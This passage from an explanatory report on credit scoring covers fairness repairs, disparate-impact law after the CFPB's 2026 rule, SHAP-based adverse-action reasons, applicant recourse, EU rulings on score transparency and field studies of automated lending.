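Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun turned this legal standard into an optimisation problem in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024). In their approach, the lender's business need becomes a set of hard limits on errors. In the example, the current scorecard wrongly refuses 140 of the 880 people who would repay (15.9%) and approves 40 of the 120 who would default (33.3%), and an alternative may not exceed either figure. The auditor then picks a measure of disparity, such as the gap between the groups' wrongful-refusal rates, and a computer searches for the model h that solves

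minimise |R_A(h) − R_B(h)| subject to R(h) ≤ 15.9% and D(h) ≤ 33.3%

where R is the share of good borrowers the model refuses, overall or in one group, and D is the share of defaulters it approves. The credit-history scorecard refuses 7.4% of good borrowers in group A and 29.4% in group B, a gap of 22 percentage points. The rent scorecard refuses 13.0% and 20.6%, a gap of 7.6 points, and stays within both limits.

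The search can also prove that no alternative exists. A solver can divide the possible weights into regions and calculate the smallest gap that any model in each region could have. If no region could contain a model that beats the current one, the lender has evidence that it did not overlook a fairer option.

That proof covers only linear models, and only the variables and records in the search. If the lender had never collected rent records, the solver could not have found the rent scorecard. It could also miss a boosted model that does better than any linear one. Simple models still have an advantage here, because a solver can search them completely. A lender searching among boosted trees usually has to try many combinations of settings and variables and keep the best, so failing to find an alternative is weak evidence that none exists.

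### What repairs cost

A fairer model may also be slightly less profitable for the lender. If the lender in the example earns £100 on each repaid loan and loses £600 on each default, both scorecards earn £50,000. A third scorecard might raise the ratio to 0.95 but approve 730 people who repay and 42 who default. It would earn £47,800, or 4.4% less.

In *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2022), Nikita Kozodoi, Johannes Jacob and Stefan Lessmann used real credit data to compare how much profit lenders would keep under different methods of reducing discrimination, applied before, during or after training. They found that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost, and that methods applied during training balanced profit and fairness well. They recommend judging a scorecard by whether its error rates are similar across groups. Hurlin and colleagues note that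 this criterion accounts for the different costs of mistakes.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues tested a method of this kind on eight public credit datasets, treating people aged 25 or under as the group to protect. They trained each model to minimise

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' scores

where λ sets how much the gap matters. The gap is the average distance between the two groups' predicted risks after sorting each group from lowest to highest. If three young borrowers have predicted risks of 5%, 9% and 16%, and three older ones have 2%, 6% and 10%, the distances are 3, 3 and 6 points, and the gap is 4 points. The researchers calculated it separately for borrowers who repaid and those who defaulted, then added the two. Because it covers the whole range of scores, the repair depends less on where the lender later sets its cut-off.

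The table shows the AUC of three models without the penalty and with a mild one (λ = 0.1). The hybrid adds a neural network to the logistic formula.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit cards | 0.722 → 0.718 | 0.777 → 0.772 | 0.774 → 0.774 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 → 0.669 | 0.856 → 0.833 | 0.850 → 0.849 |
| South German credit | 0.818 → 0.819 | 0.817 → 0.822 | 0.823 → 0.824 |
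| UK credit | 0.712 → 0.709 | 0.729 → 0.726 | 0.722 → 0.725 |
| Vehicle loans | 0.631 → 0.595 | 0.638 → 0.500 | 0.641 → 0.611 |

On seven of the eight datasets, the mild penalty lowered logistic regression's AUC by no more than 0.004. The exception was vehicle loans, where the neural network also became no better than guessing. Stronger penalties reduced AUC more. At λ = 1, the hybrid's AUC fell to 0.665 on the Taiwan data and 0.513 on the vehicle loans.

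The same λ can shrink the gap by different amounts in different models, so the researchers also compared the models at equal gaps. On the Taiwan and Give Me Some Credit data, the flexible models predicted much better to begin with and also kept more accuracy at a given gap. On most of the other datasets the three models performed about equally, and on the South German data logistic regression reached a small gap more directly. Complex models therefore seem to offer more scope for reducing disparities where they have found patterns that the simple model missed, and little or no extra scope elsewhere. Blattner and colleagues' test is consistent with this, since their supervised complex models had smaller gaps and better predictions than the five-variable formula.

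As in the 14-dataset benchmark, the logistic regression did not use a scorecard's bands, which may explain part of the flexible models' lead. The results are about age, and gaps between racial groups may respond differently.

Adjusting a model to reduce disparities can make it harder to understand. In a simulation with interactions between variables, Medina-Olivares and colleagues checked whether the hybrid's readable weights pointed in the right direction. For the worst-affected variable, a change that should have raised a person's risk according to its weight lowered the full model's prediction for 4% of people. At λ = 1, this happened for 42% of people, so a loan officer who relied on the weight would have given them the wrong advice.

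### Repairing a scorecard, boosted trees and a neural network

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* applied a different repair to each of three models. This is the Southern European preprint in which a neural network had a lower adverse impact ratio than logistic regression.

The repair for logistic regression was reweighing, which changes how much each past borrower counts in training. Suppose 200 of 1,000 past borrowers belong to a disadvantaged group and 50 of them defaulted, while 100 of the other 800 did. Each borrower's weight is

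(share of borrowers in the group × share with that outcome) / share with both

A defaulter in the disadvantaged group gets a weight of (0.20 × 0.15) / 0.05 = 0.6, and a borrower in that group who repaid gets 1.13. The weighted default rate is then 15% in both groups, so the model is less likely to treat features common in the disadvantaged group as signs of risk.

For the boosted trees, the author used adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the first model's internal signals and penalises the first model when those predictions are correct. For the neural network, the author left the model as it was and changed decisions only for applicants close to the cut-off.

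| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, reweighed | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.734 | 0.723 |
| Boosted trees, adversarial debiasing | Not stated | 0.84 | Not stated | 0.765 |
| Neural network, changed near the cut-off | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.792 | Not stated |

The repairs raised the ratio by 0.18 for logistic regression and 0.23 for the neural network, while the unrepaired models differed by only 0.09. All three repaired models were above the 0.80 threshold, and the unrepaired scorecard was below it. If these figures are right, repairing a model matters more than choosing its type, and the repaired boosted trees are a better choice than the repaired scorecard because they have almost the same ratio and a higher AUC.

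The preprint's approval figures contradict each other, however, so the sizes of these gains are unreliable. The 0.011 drop in AUC is easier to believe because it resembles the small losses that Medina-Olivares and colleagues found on most datasets. Nayak also reports that a model that included boosted trees trained with a limit on group gaps had smaller gaps and a higher AUC than ordinary boosting, though the abstract does not give ordinary boosting's gaps.

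If the 25% default rate in the reweighing example reflects real risk, the reweighed model will tend to understate it, and some of the people it newly approves will default. But in the preprint, reweighing roughly halved the gap in approvals among people who would repay, which suggests that some of the new approvals went to people who had been wrongly refused.

Some adjustments also raise legal problems. Changing decisions near the cut-off normally means favouring applicants because of their group, which US lenders generally may not do. Reweighing uses group membership only in training, so the finished scorecard can score applicants without it.

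### Upstart and its monitor

Researchers can choose how much accuracy to give up in an experiment, but a commercial lender has to be persuaded to give it up. Upstart, a US online lending platform, uses machine learning and considers applicants' education and employment as well as their credit files. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart quoted a higher price to a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, than to a similar graduate of New York University. Later that year, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, examine its model as an independent monitor.

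The monitor published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It checked whether any variable acted as a close stand-in for race, whether approvals and prices differed between groups, and whether a less discriminatory model was available. It found a substantial gap in approvals between Black and white applicants. It also found alternative models that narrowed the gap with some loss of accuracy.

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on whether the loss was acceptable. The monitor argued that an alternative model should count as viable if its performance fell within the statistical uncertainty around the existing model's. Upstart did not accept this approach, and the final report recorded an impasse.

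The monitor's standard has a sensible basis, since a lender cannot claim to need an advantage that its own data can't reliably detect. But the result depends on the size of the test sample. If the existing model's AUC is 0.750, give or take 0.004, an alternative at 0.747 qualifies. With ten times as many test loans, the margin would shrink to about 0.0013, and the same alternative would fail. A lender with millions of loans could also lose a significant amount of money from a difference too small to show up in a modest test sample. The law did not specify how large a difference was acceptable.

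### The 2026 change to US lending law

The duty behind these searches comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress passed it in 1974 to ban credit discrimination by sex and marital status, and in 1976 added race, religion, age and other characteristics. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, applied an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. The commentary stated that people could use this test to challenge neutral factors in a credit scoring system, so lenders had the same reason to check a scorecard as to check a neural network.

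On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, published a rule that removed the test from 21 July. The Bureau now holds that the Act does not cover disparate impact. A lender may not design or apply a neutral criterion as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage a protected group, but an unintended effect is not a violation. On this reading, the lender in the example could keep the scorecard with a ratio of 0.75 even if it knew about the equally accurate one with 0.89, unless it meant to disadvantage group B.

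The CFPB set out its reasoning in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under other laws partly because their text refers to the results of an action, as in a ban on practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee. The Bureau found no such wording in this Act. It noted that the original regulation was based only on legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. It also worried that this effects test pushed lenders to consider race or sex when designing their policies, and deterred innovation.

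The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, and most opposed the change. Opponents argued that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" when it first recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971, shortly before Congress wrote the Act. They pointed out that the Act tells courts setting punitive damages to consider whether a violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are not. They also cited a section of the Fair Housing Act that the Supreme Court read as covering disparate impact even though the section doesn't mention effects. The Bureau replied that the Court had barely explained that part of its decision, and that the older case it relied on involved a more ambiguous law.

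Many opponents raised AI directly. Intent is hard to prove when a model learns its own weights, and the lender's staff may not have known that a combination of variables would disadvantage a group. The Bureau treated the possibility that the rule could have such consequences as beside the point more than it disputed it, answering policy objections by saying that "policy cannot override the law". But its concern about lenders considering race matters for adjusting models, because reweighing, score penalties and searches for alternatives all require information about applicants' groups at some stage.

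Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the federal court in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. According to NCLC, the Alliance argues that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the Bureau's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and that the Bureau's acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor, is among the firms representing the Alliance. The Alliance did not ask for a temporary block, so the rule took effect as planned. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers, both represented by NCLC, filed a second case in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing at that time.

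Even if the rule survives, courts don't have to follow the Bureau's reading, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that the Act covers disparate impact, and two other appeals courts have assumed so without deciding. A borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim, but now has to persuade the court to reject the Bureau's interpretation.

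The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans, and a 2015 Supreme Court decision allows disparate-impact claims under it. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog that favours the CFPB's rule, notes that the 2015 decision remains binding. The blog expects the CFPB's rule to matter most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. A lender that uses the same type of model for mortgages and credit cards may therefore have a reason under federal law to search for a fairer version of the mortgage model but not the credit card model.

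Federal supervision has also weakened. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations.

State law fills part of the gap. New Jersey recently adopted regulations that expressly apply disparate impact to lending, and Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may break state law. Massachusetts also has strong protections, and its attorney general reached a settlement with the student lender Earnest in 2025 over its automated underwriting. A national credit card issuer may still have to look for fairer models because of the states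 it lends in, while a lender in a state without such a law has much less reason to.

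## Explaining and contesting a decision

Someone who has been refused credit needs to know why, and how to correct the reason if it is wrong. US lenders must tell applicants the main reasons for a refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself imposes this duty, so it survives the 2026 rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B. How useful the reasons are depends partly on how the lender gets them from its model.

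### From a score to a reason

With a cut-off of 20%, the lender refuses the applicant with a missed payment and high card use under both the scorecard and the boosted trees.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a method developed at the US bank Wells Fargo. The lender picks a reference applicant it would approve, then divides the difference between the two scores among the facts on which the two people differ. In a scorecard, each fact contributes

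E = b × (applicant's value − reference applicant's value)

where b is the fact's weight. Compared with someone who has neither flag, the missed payment contributes 0.8 and high card use contributes 1.2. These add up to the whole difference between the two scores, so high card use is the first reason and the missed payment is the second.

The trees have no fixed weight for either fact, so each fact's effect on the score depends on which one the lender adds first. Adding the missed payment first raises the score by 0.2, and adding high card use then raises it by 2.0. In the opposite order, high card use adds 1.0 and the missed payment adds 1.2. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each fact's effect over all possible orders. This gives 0.7 for the missed payment and 1.5 for high card use.

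| | Scorecard | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the missed payment | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fall in score without the missed payment | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Contribution of high card use | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Fall in score without high card use | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Both models give the same reasons in the same order, but the numbers mean different things. In the scorecard, a fact's contribution is the amount the score would fall without it. In the trees, SHAP splits the two facts' combined effect between them, so it understates how much she would gain by fixing either one.

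Standard SHAP compares the applicant with a sample of other applicants instead of a single reference person. Calculating one comparison exactly takes a prediction for every combination of facts, or about a million for 20 facts, so software approximates the answer for larger models.

Even with a scorecard, the reasons for the same refusal can change with the reference point. According to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), US guidance lets lenders compare a refused applicant with the average applicant or with people who only just passed. Suppose 30% of all applicants recently missed a payment and 60% have high card use. If the comparison is with the average applicant, the missed payment contributes 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56 and high card use contributes 1.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.48, so the missed payment is now the first reason.

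Overlapping variables can also make a notice repeat the same reason. Nair and colleagues simulated 50,000 credit card customers and fitted a neural network with ten variables, constrained so that more late payments could never lower the predicted risk. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 85.8%, three measures of late payment accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the difference between that risk and the reference person's, and a short credit history accounted for 26%. A list of the top four reasons would mention late payment three times. When the researchers treated the three measures as one, late payment accounted for 76%, which left room in the notice for other reasons.

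They also object to the bands in ordinary scorecards. If the score jumps at 80% card use, a lender could approve someone at 79.9% and refuse someone at 80.1% with no sensible reason for the difference. Tree ensembles have jumps too, but usually smaller ones because they combine many trees. A neural network can avoid jumps altogether.

### Testing the explanation tools

Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab to test whether commercial tools identify the right reasons for a credit model's decisions. They used US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and models that included a logistic regression (AUC 0.820) and an XGBoost model (AUC 0.871). Five companies, and the researchers using their own versions of SHAP and LIME, identified four reasons for each of 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk was above 10%.

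Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's decisions, so the researchers used indirect tests. In one, they looked for other applicants who matched the refused person on the four named variables and checked whether the model would refuse them too. In another, they improved each named variable and checked whether the predicted risk fell more than when they improved variables chosen at random.

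Some tools chose the variables with the largest positive SHAP values, which are those that raised the predicted risk most. These tools did well on both simple and complex models. The other tools did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones, and some did no better than a random choice. They either used LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's predictions for slightly altered copies of the applicant, or ranked variables by the size of their SHAP values, whether they raised or lowered the risk.

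A tool that ignores whether a factor raised or lowered the risk score can produce absurd notices. If a 20-year credit history lowered an applicant's score by 1.5 and no other factor changed it as much, the tool would list the long history as the main reason for refusing her.

The good tools mostly agreed. When they disagreed about a complex model, it was often because the model used several similar variables, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and the tools picked different ones. Most of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers grouped related variables. Choosing a poor tool therefore matters less with a simple model, but a lender that chooses carefully can get reliable reasons from a complex one.

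The credit bureau hid some variable names, so the researchers could not test the wording that applicants would read. The researchers also hid which company's tool produced which result, so a lender cannot use the study to avoid the bad tools.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP and LIME on a model that combined boosted trees with a neural network. They trained it on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. Eight of the ten most important variables were the same under both methods, but the order often differed. The rank correlation was 0.43, which means the methods agreed on the order of about 71% of pairs of variables, where chance would give 50%. That order largely determines which reasons appear in a notice that lists only four.

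### When a language model writes the explanation

SHAP values are hard for most applicants to understand, so some researchers have proposed giving them to a language model that writes a short explanation. Pratama and Tseng built such a system and checked its output. They gave the model the applicant's details, the predicted risk, and the four factors that most affected the prediction, including whether each raised or lowered the risk. They told it to write two or three sentences and set it to always choose the most likely next word, to limit made-up details.

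In one case, the written explanation described three factors as raising the applicant's risk, but the SHAP and LIME results showed they lowered it. An applicant who believed the explanation might have tried to change things that were helping her.

This is one documented failure, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. The language model also had only 2.7 billion weights, far fewer than leading models. A stronger model would probably make this mistake less often, but the audit didn't test one.

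Pratama and Tseng partly blame unstable inputs, because income raised the estimated risk for some applicants and lowered it for others in almost equal numbers. A sensible model would produce this pattern, since a below-average income should raise an applicant's risk and an above-average one should lower it. The pattern does make the writing task harder, because the language model cannot rely on a general rule that income is good or bad.

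The paper recommends checking the explanation after the language model writes it. A short program could compare each factor and its direction with the original list and reject any explanation that doesn't match. A lender could also skip the language model and fill in a standard sentence for each reason. The result would be less fluent, but it could not reverse a factor's direction unless the template itself was wrong.

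### Accurate reasons that don't help

Another applicant in Nair and colleagues' simulation had a predicted risk of 29.4%, above the 25% cut-off. About 59% of the difference between her and the reference person came from her short credit history, and 36% came from recent credit inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for credit. These reasons may be accurate, but she can do little about either except wait.

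Recourse is a change an applicant can actually make that would turn a refusal into an approval. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, search for it by solving

minimise cost(a) subject to f(x + a) = approve, with a feasible

where x is the applicant's current data, a is a set of changes, and f is the lender's decision. Feasible changes exclude impossible ones, such as becoming younger or cancelling a past default. For a linear model such as a scorecard, a solver can find the easiest change or prove that none exists.

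Even a very simple scorecard can leave someone with no recourse. Suppose the lender adds a flag for anyone who has ever defaulted, with a weight of 1.8. An applicant with that flag and no other problems has z = −3 + 1.8 = −1.2, a predicted risk of 23.1%. With a cut-off of 20%, the lender will refuse her for as long as it uses this scorecard, however well she manages her money. She can see exactly why she was refused, but she can't change the reason. She would qualify today if the cut-off were 25%, or once her default was more than two years old if the flag covered only the past two years.

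Ustun and colleagues found the same problem in real data on 30,000 credit card customers. They trained a series of logistic regressions, each with a larger penalty that pushed it to use fewer variables. The models with a small penalty gave every refused person some recourse. As the penalty rose, the models dropped variables that people could change, and fewer people had recourse. Among those who still had it, the median person had to move at least one variable by 39 percentiles instead of 20. The models' error rates barely changed. People lost recourse because of a variable recording whether they had ever defaulted, and the researchers suggest replacing it with one for recent defaults.

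They don't claim that shorter models always offer less recourse. But a lender that simplified its scorecard and checked only its accuracy could shut some people out of credit without noticing.

The training data can matter as much as the formula. In another test, Ustun and colleagues trained one logistic regression on all age groups and another without anyone under 35, then set both cut-offs to approve 10% of people. To get approved, the median young adult needed to move a variable by at least 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. Both models are equally easy to read, but a lender that has rarely served young people could end up with one like the second.

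### Does a simple model offer more recourse?

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, compared recourse across model types on three public credit datasets. For each refused person, they tried every possible change to each variable, within limits such as that age cannot fall. They also checked whether a notice listing the top four variables from SHAP would include any that could get the person approved if changed on its own.

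| Dataset | Model | Refused people with no recourse | One change would be enough | Of those, SHAP named such a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit lines | Logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 55% |
| Home equity credit lines | XGBoost | 53.1% | 25.3% | 70% |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 7.4% | 74.2% | 0% |
| German credit | XGBoost | 11.8% | 68.2% | 1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 15.6% | 72.4% | 73% |
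| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 11.5% | 76.0% | 75% |

The last column is calculated from the published shares. Everyone else who was refused needed to change two or more variables at once.

Logistic regression left fewer people without recourse than XGBoost on two of the three datasets. On the third, XGBoost did slightly better, and a random forest left only 0.2% of refused people without recourse. Simple models therefore have some advantage, but it varies too much between datasets for a lender to rely on it.

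The last column is less favourable to simple models, because SHAP was no better at naming a useful change for logistic regression than for XGBoost. It failed almost completely on the German data, where people could change only nine of the 36 variables. Excluding variables that nobody can change helped, but on the home equity data, 70% of the SHAP notices for logistic regression still named no change that would work on its own. This was partly because 59% of refused people had no such change available.

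Cheon and colleagues propose replacing SHAP values in notices with a responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to one variable that would lead to approval. Suppose an applicant with three loans could have two, one or none, and the model would approve her with two or none. The score for her number of loans is then 2/3. A lender would list only variables with a score above zero, and would know when to tell someone that no single change will help. But the score treats every possible change as equally likely, although halving a debt is harder than cutting it by a tenth.

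Flexible models can also make it hard to tell rejected applicants what to change. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with exact amounts, XGBoost rejected an applicant who was using 99% of her available credit. It would approve her if she cut that to 66%, but not if she cut it to 55%. It would approve another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, only if her income fell by at least 581. Advising the first to use less credit or the second to earn more could therefore still leave them rejected.

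A plain logistic regression avoids the first problem because each variable always pushes the score in one direction, but that direction can be wrong. For one 28-year-old in Ustun and colleagues' test, the changes that would have led to approval included having one more payment that was 60 to 89 days late. A likely cause is that the counts of late payments overlap, which can lead a logistic regression to give one of them a misleading weight. Lenders can constrain the direction of each variable in either type of model. Nair and colleagues' constrained neural network had an AUC of 0.797 on test data, against 0.787 for the unconstrained one, so the constraint need not reduce accuracy.

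Blattner and Spiess set a more realistic task by asking companies to find changes that could get each of 3,000 refused applicants approved within a year. The companies' tools did better with simple models. Complex models used hundreds of variables, each with only a small effect, so changing the ones the tools identified often wasn't enough unless the applicant made many changes or very large ones.

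The researchers warn against reading this as a case for simple models. A scorecard with few variables may ignore real improvements in someone's finances that a larger model would count. An applicant's changes may also have side effects, for example if she pays off her credit cards by taking out a personal loan.

### Unequal effort

A lender can approve men and women at the same rate and still make it harder for refused women to qualify later. Suppose it refuses applicants whose predicted risk is above 20%, and these include ten men at 21% and ten women at 35%. To qualify, each man would need to lower z, the log-odds of the predicted risk, by 0.06, and each woman by 0.77, more than 12 times as much. An adverse impact ratio would not show this difference because it compares only approval rates.

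*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) uses mortgage data to measure effort, defined as the smallest weighted change that would get a refused applicant approved. Refused women needed more effort than refused men even when the model met standard fairness criteria, which compare approvals or error rates.

The researchers then added the effort gap to the quantity the model minimises in training. This cut the gap by more than half, while predictive performance changed modestly and expected losses stayed broadly stable. A second version allowed for knock-on effects, such as a higher income lowering an applicant's debt ratio. It cut the gap by more than 90%, but predictions worsened more and expected losses rose.

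Some of the original gap may reflect real differences in default risk between the refused men and women. If so, closing it would misstate some people's risk. The method also relies on the lender's judgement of how hard each change is. An extra £200 a month is easier to find for someone who can work overtime than for someone caring for a child, and the lender's records probably won't show which applicant is which.

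Fang and colleagues suggest that applicants could challenge an unequal burden under Regulation B's effects test. The CFPB has since removed that test, though a court could still allow such a claim.

### Can consumers spot a mistake?

Most of these tests compare an explanation with the model that produced it, but an applicant also has to read the explanation and notice if something is wrong. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment in which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested whether people could do this.

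The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults and showed each of them five credit decisions about invented applicants. The participants imagined being each applicant, accepted or challenged the decision, and earned money for right answers. Two of the decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals, each with a different cause:

- The algorithm used false data, a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
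- It relied on one fact, a debt collection account, and ignored an income of £180,000 and low use of available credit.
- It failed to consider a relevant fact, an income of £280,000.

The algorithm was a small decision tree, one of the easiest kinds of model to explain. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four explanations. One listed all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants, but did not describe how the algorithm used it. Another listed only the facts the algorithm considered, how much each one mattered and in which direction. A third combined elements of both, and a fourth added the exact decision rule.

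| | All available data | Important facts | Combined | Combined, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the false data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged reliance on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the missing fact | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Some of these figures are calculated from rounded differences.

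Most people noticed the false data whichever explanation they saw. When the fault was in the algorithm's reasoning, people who saw more of that reasoning were less likely to challenge it. Adding the exact rule to the combined explanation lowered the share who challenged the algorithm's reliance on one fact by 12 percentage points. Yet people who saw any of the three explanations of the algorithm's reasoning felt more confident than those who saw only the data.

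About 94% of participants in every group accepted the correct refusal, so the group that saw only the data was better at telling good decisions from bad ones rather than just more suspicious.

Belton and colleagues suggest that a clear rule leads people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether the rule makes sense. Someone who reads "refuse if there is a recent debt collection account" can confirm that there was one and accept the refusal. Belton and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors, which also found that showing people more information about a model could make its mistakes harder to detect.

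The experiment is a limited guide to real refusals. The researchers used their own simplified predictions to decide which refusals were wrong. Every group received some explanation, so the results don't show whether explanations help at all. Someone whose own mortgage is at stake would probably try harder than a paid participant, but no researcher would warn her that the algorithm makes mistakes.

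The results suggest that a lender can't rely on its customers to find and fix faults in a model, though they don't contradict Rudin's argument that experts can do this with models they can read. Customers are good at noticing errors in facts about themselves, so it makes sense for a notice to show them their data.

### The legal route in the United States

US law does not require lenders to tell applicants how they could get approved. Blattner and Spiess explain that lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, or for offering worse terms because of a credit report, but need not describe the rules behind the decision or say whether a value was too high or too low. Guidance discourages listing more than four reasons. The official list of sample reasons includes "length of employment", but an applicant given that reason can't tell whether she changed jobs too recently or the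 lender had her start date wrong.

The duty covers the whole decision, not only the model's part in it. If a lender refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy, the bankruptcy is the reason even if the model gave the applicant a good score.

The legal requirement to explain decisions also applies to complex models. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB reminded lenders that use approximate methods to explain such models that they must validate the accuracy of the results, but it did not specify how. Validation matters because some explanation tools on sale did no better than picking variables at random in tests by Blattner and Spiess.

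If the listed reason is a missed payment that never happened, the applicant can dispute it with the credit bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate. The lender may have taken up to 30 days to send the notice, so she could wait two months before she can apply again with a correct file, whether the lender used a scorecard or a neural network. That delay is an inconvenience when she wants a credit card, but it may cause a family to lose a house they are trying to buy.

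### Secret scores and the EU court

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, has said that it uses logistic regression to calculate its scores. This is among the simplest methods used in credit scoring, but SCHUFA has treated the weights as a trade secret, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted this in 2014. Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced effort to reverse-engineer the score.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when a company can make a fully automated decision that significantly affects someone. Where it allows such a decision, the person can generally ask for human review and contest the result. They also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

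After a lender refused her credit, a German woman asked the credit bureau SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but withheld the weights, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender would not know how the score worked, and the bureau would know but have no duty to explain it.

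In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the company that became Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be one acceptable approach.

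A company can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its formula secret. If it believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the affected person's right to an explanation.

Neither ruling depends on the type of model. A bureau could publish every weight in its scorecard and still not explain a decision clearly to a customer. A lender with a deep model could explain its decision by changing the customer's data and running the model again. Whether it used the scorecard or the trees, the lender could tell the applicant with both flags that it would have approved her without the missed payment.

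The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only for high-risk systems. If lawmakers adopted the ECB's proposal to exclude logistic regression from that category, people scored with these models would generally not have this right and would have to rely on the GDPR.

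## Field comparisons of automated and human lending

Simulations on past loan records leave out most of what happens inside a working lender. Staff may override a score, work toward a bonus or leave a difficult file until last, and a manager decides what to charge. Field studies compare real lenders, or parts of one lender, that differ in these practices.

Fair comparisons of automated and human lending are hard to find. Costello, Down and Mehta, who ran an experiment with 428 lenders that rely on machine-generated risk scores, point out that lenders that favour relationships with borrowers also choose pay schemes and working habits that suit this approach. If these lenders' loans perform better, staff discretion may not be the reason. The most convincing studies therefore use settings where chance decided who handled an application, or where credit risk could not explain the result.

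### Automating the paperwork

In 2020 and 2021, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program lent about $800 billion to small businesses through private lenders. The government set each loan at 2.5 times a firm's monthly payroll and guaranteed it in full, so lenders had no default risk to assess. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), Howell, Kuchler and colleagues could therefore study automated processing separately from any model that predicts default.

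In a study of 4.2 million loans, researchers inferred business owners' race from names and locations. Fintech lenders, which process applications online with little staff involvement, made 17.4% of these loans but 53.6% of the loans to Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of fintech loans, 6.2% of loans from the four largest banks and 3.3% from small banks.

Firms could choose where to apply, so two other comparisons are more informative. In the first, 20 small and medium-sized banks automated their processing partway through the program, mostly by handing it to outside software companies. The share of their loans that went to Black-owned firms rose from 4.4% to 12.0%. Lending to these firms was also growing elsewhere, so the increase relative to similar banks that did not automate was smaller, at 6 percentage points. It was 4.3 points after the researchers adjusted for loan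 size, location and industry.

In the second comparison, the online marketplace Lendio sent about 280,000 completed applications to banks and fintech lenders almost at random, and applicants had no say in where theirs went. At fintech lenders, Black-owned firms were as likely as other firms to get a loan. At banks, they were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get one and 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan from any lender.

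Cost is part of the explanation. Lenders earned a 5% fee on loans of up to $350,000, or about $1,200 on the average loan to a Black-owned firm ($24,315) and about $5,500 on the average loan to a white-owned firm ($110,317). A bank with more applications than its staff could process had a reason to start with the large ones, while automation made small loans worth processing.

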